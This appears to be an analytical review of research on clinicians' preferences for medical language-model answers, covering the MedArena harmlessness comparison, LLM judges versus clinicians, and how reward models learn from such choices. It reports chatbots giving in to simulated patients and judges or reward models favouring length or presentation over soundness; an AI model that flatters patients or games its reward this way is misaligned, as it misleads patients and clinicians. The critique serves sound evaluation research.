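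The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, which the paper contrasts with 7.2% for a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred of the 12 models in the results table, with a preference score of 0.73 against 0.82 for GPT-OSS 120B and overlapping confidence intervals. Clinicians liked the two models about equally, so the comparison shows that similarly popular models can have very different failure rates, not that clinicians favoured the more dangerous one.

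Across the 12 models, popularity says almost nothing about harmlessness. The published preference scores and failure rates have a correlation of about −0.06. (A figure in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table. If it were right, and higher scores mean greater popularity, the more popular models would be the safer ones.)

The gap between 18.0% and 7.2% is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of ratings per model, but the narrow confidence intervals around the average ratings suggest about 2,000 for each. With that many independent ratings, the gap would be roughly ten times its standard error.

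A more serious problem is that the models did not all answer the same questions. Specialists chose models relevant to their work, and failure rates varied widely between specialties. Across all models, answers failed on harmlessness in 31.2% of pathology cases and 1.4% of reproductive health cases. Suppose two equally safe models both failed at these rates and answered questions only from these two specialties. If 56% of the first model's questions were about pathology, it would fail about 18% of the time. If 19% of the second model's questions were about pathology, it would fail about 7% of the time.

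The actual mix of questions each model received is unknown, so differences in the questions could explain all of the gap or none of it. Image-based questions, which had especially high failure rates, can't explain it, because neither model received any. Elhassan and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled comparison of models, but in their conclusion they still present the gap as relevant to deployment.

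### The same clinician and the same question

A better test uses the 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose between two answers to the same question and also rated both, so the mix of questions can't distort the result. The table is calculated from the published rates.

| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
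| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians' preferences track safety much better than the paper's title implies. When the two answers' ratings differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46% of choices showed no advantage in harmlessness, but in most of those cases the two answers had the same rating, so the clinician couldn't have chosen a safer one.

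However, the agreement may be inflated, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything, including harmlessness. Asking one clinician to choose between the answers and another to rate them would remove this effect.

The ties also affect training, because a reward model learns from every choice, including those between equally safe answers, and so learns whatever decided them. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict clinicians' choices from two sets of features, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, scored 0.588. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two sets largely carry the same information. Completeness is also more than a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning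 sign is unsafe.

The evidence on style in *MedArena* is similarly mixed. The answers that clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. But adjusting for length and formatting hardly changed the models' preference scores (the adjusted and unadjusted scores had a correlation of 0.96). Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the 1,571 preferences. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy.

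### Can a language model replace the clinicians?

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges match clinicians. They had trained a model to answer questions about hospital patients, such as which treatment to start next. Two orthopaedic surgeons compared its answers on spine cases with those of three other models, and two family doctors did the same for cases involving obesity. None of the doctors knew which model had written each answer.

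Five language models then judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each model matched the clinicians on the pairs where both clinicians agreed. The last row gives the same figure for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Judge | Spine cases | Obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% |
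| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 98.7% | 77.9% |

In the spine cases, answer length would have predicted the surgeons' shared preference better than any of the five models did. This doesn't prove that the surgeons were rewarding length, because the researchers' own model wrote long answers that may also have been better. But the surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, and that model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, so the surgeons can't have read most of the answers in full.

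The family doctors took longer but agreed with each other on only 47% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance, while the surgeons agreed on 78%. The judges' higher scores in the obesity cases therefore cover only the half of the pairs on which the doctors agreed, since the other half had no shared preference for a judge to match.

The two groups also wanted different things, so no single judge could satisfy both. One surgeon valued exhaustive answers because missing something could be medical negligence, while one family doctor wanted the main point first and fewer tests because resources are limited.

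Nagar and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor result partly to a preference for its own answers. In the spine cases where its answers were compared with those of the researchers' model, the surgeons all chose the researchers' model, and GPT-5 never agreed with them. But Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 agreed with the surgeons in only 9% of these pairs, so the judges may instead have shared a preference for GPT-5's style. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models as judges and found no systematic self-preference.

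Narrower questions are easier for a model to judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three language models decided whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated patient in 95 conversations. The panel agreed with two physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the panel never labelled a chatbot as avoiding the issue, while one physician did so in 5% of conversations and the other in 11%.

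*ClinAlign* used Qwen3-32B as the judge that supplied its rewards. Lyu and colleagues validated this judge against another language model, GPT-4.1, and the two agreed 87.6% of the time, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. When Qwen3-32B checked answers against written criteria in *CLR-voyance*, its kappa with clinicians was only 0.42. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points, and combining judges did not make them more valid.

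Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B as a judge on physicians' scores, using 2 to 46 cases for each of five tasks, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the tasks, it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another. But a judge trained this way also learns the physicians' scoring habits, and the researchers suspect that one generous score came from a lenient physician.

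Such a judge can apply a panel's standards to more answers, but it can't show that the standards are right. *AI Consilium* (2026) sensibly recommends keeping physicians as the reference and checking a judge separately on each criterion. The judges in *CLR-voyance* did worst at making an overall choice between two answers, which feedback-driven alignment relies on.

### What applies to a model that returns a probability

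Some of these problems don't arise for a clinical prediction model. A predicted 61% chance of survival has no length or tone, and a clinician can't rate it as harmful just by looking at it. The developer can compare many predictions with what happened to the patients, which is rarely possible for written advice.

The need for criteria also applies to clinical prediction models. A developer who asks clinicians to choose between two risk models should show them the same patients for both and ask what was wrong with the one they rejected. The answers could become written rules, as in *ClinAlign*. If a rule concerns only the direction of an effect, ordinary software can check it in place of the judge.

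If surgeons and family doctors want different things from a language model's answers, they may also want different things from a risk model, and a reward model trained on their pooled choices would hide their disagreement.

A plausible-looking explanation might influence which risk model clinicians prefer, just as length and clarity may influence which text they prefer. This is a conjecture, and the prostate cancer experiment can't settle it.

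Researchers could test whether presentation affects clinicians' preferences by showing them two charts of the same prediction from the same model, one with five clearly named features and the other with fifteen database codes. Any consistent preference would be about presentation. They could then use the clearer chart for a model with a known fault, such as predicting higher survival at more advanced disease stages. If clinicians chose the faulty model more often when it had the clearer chart, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour clear charts over sound predictions.
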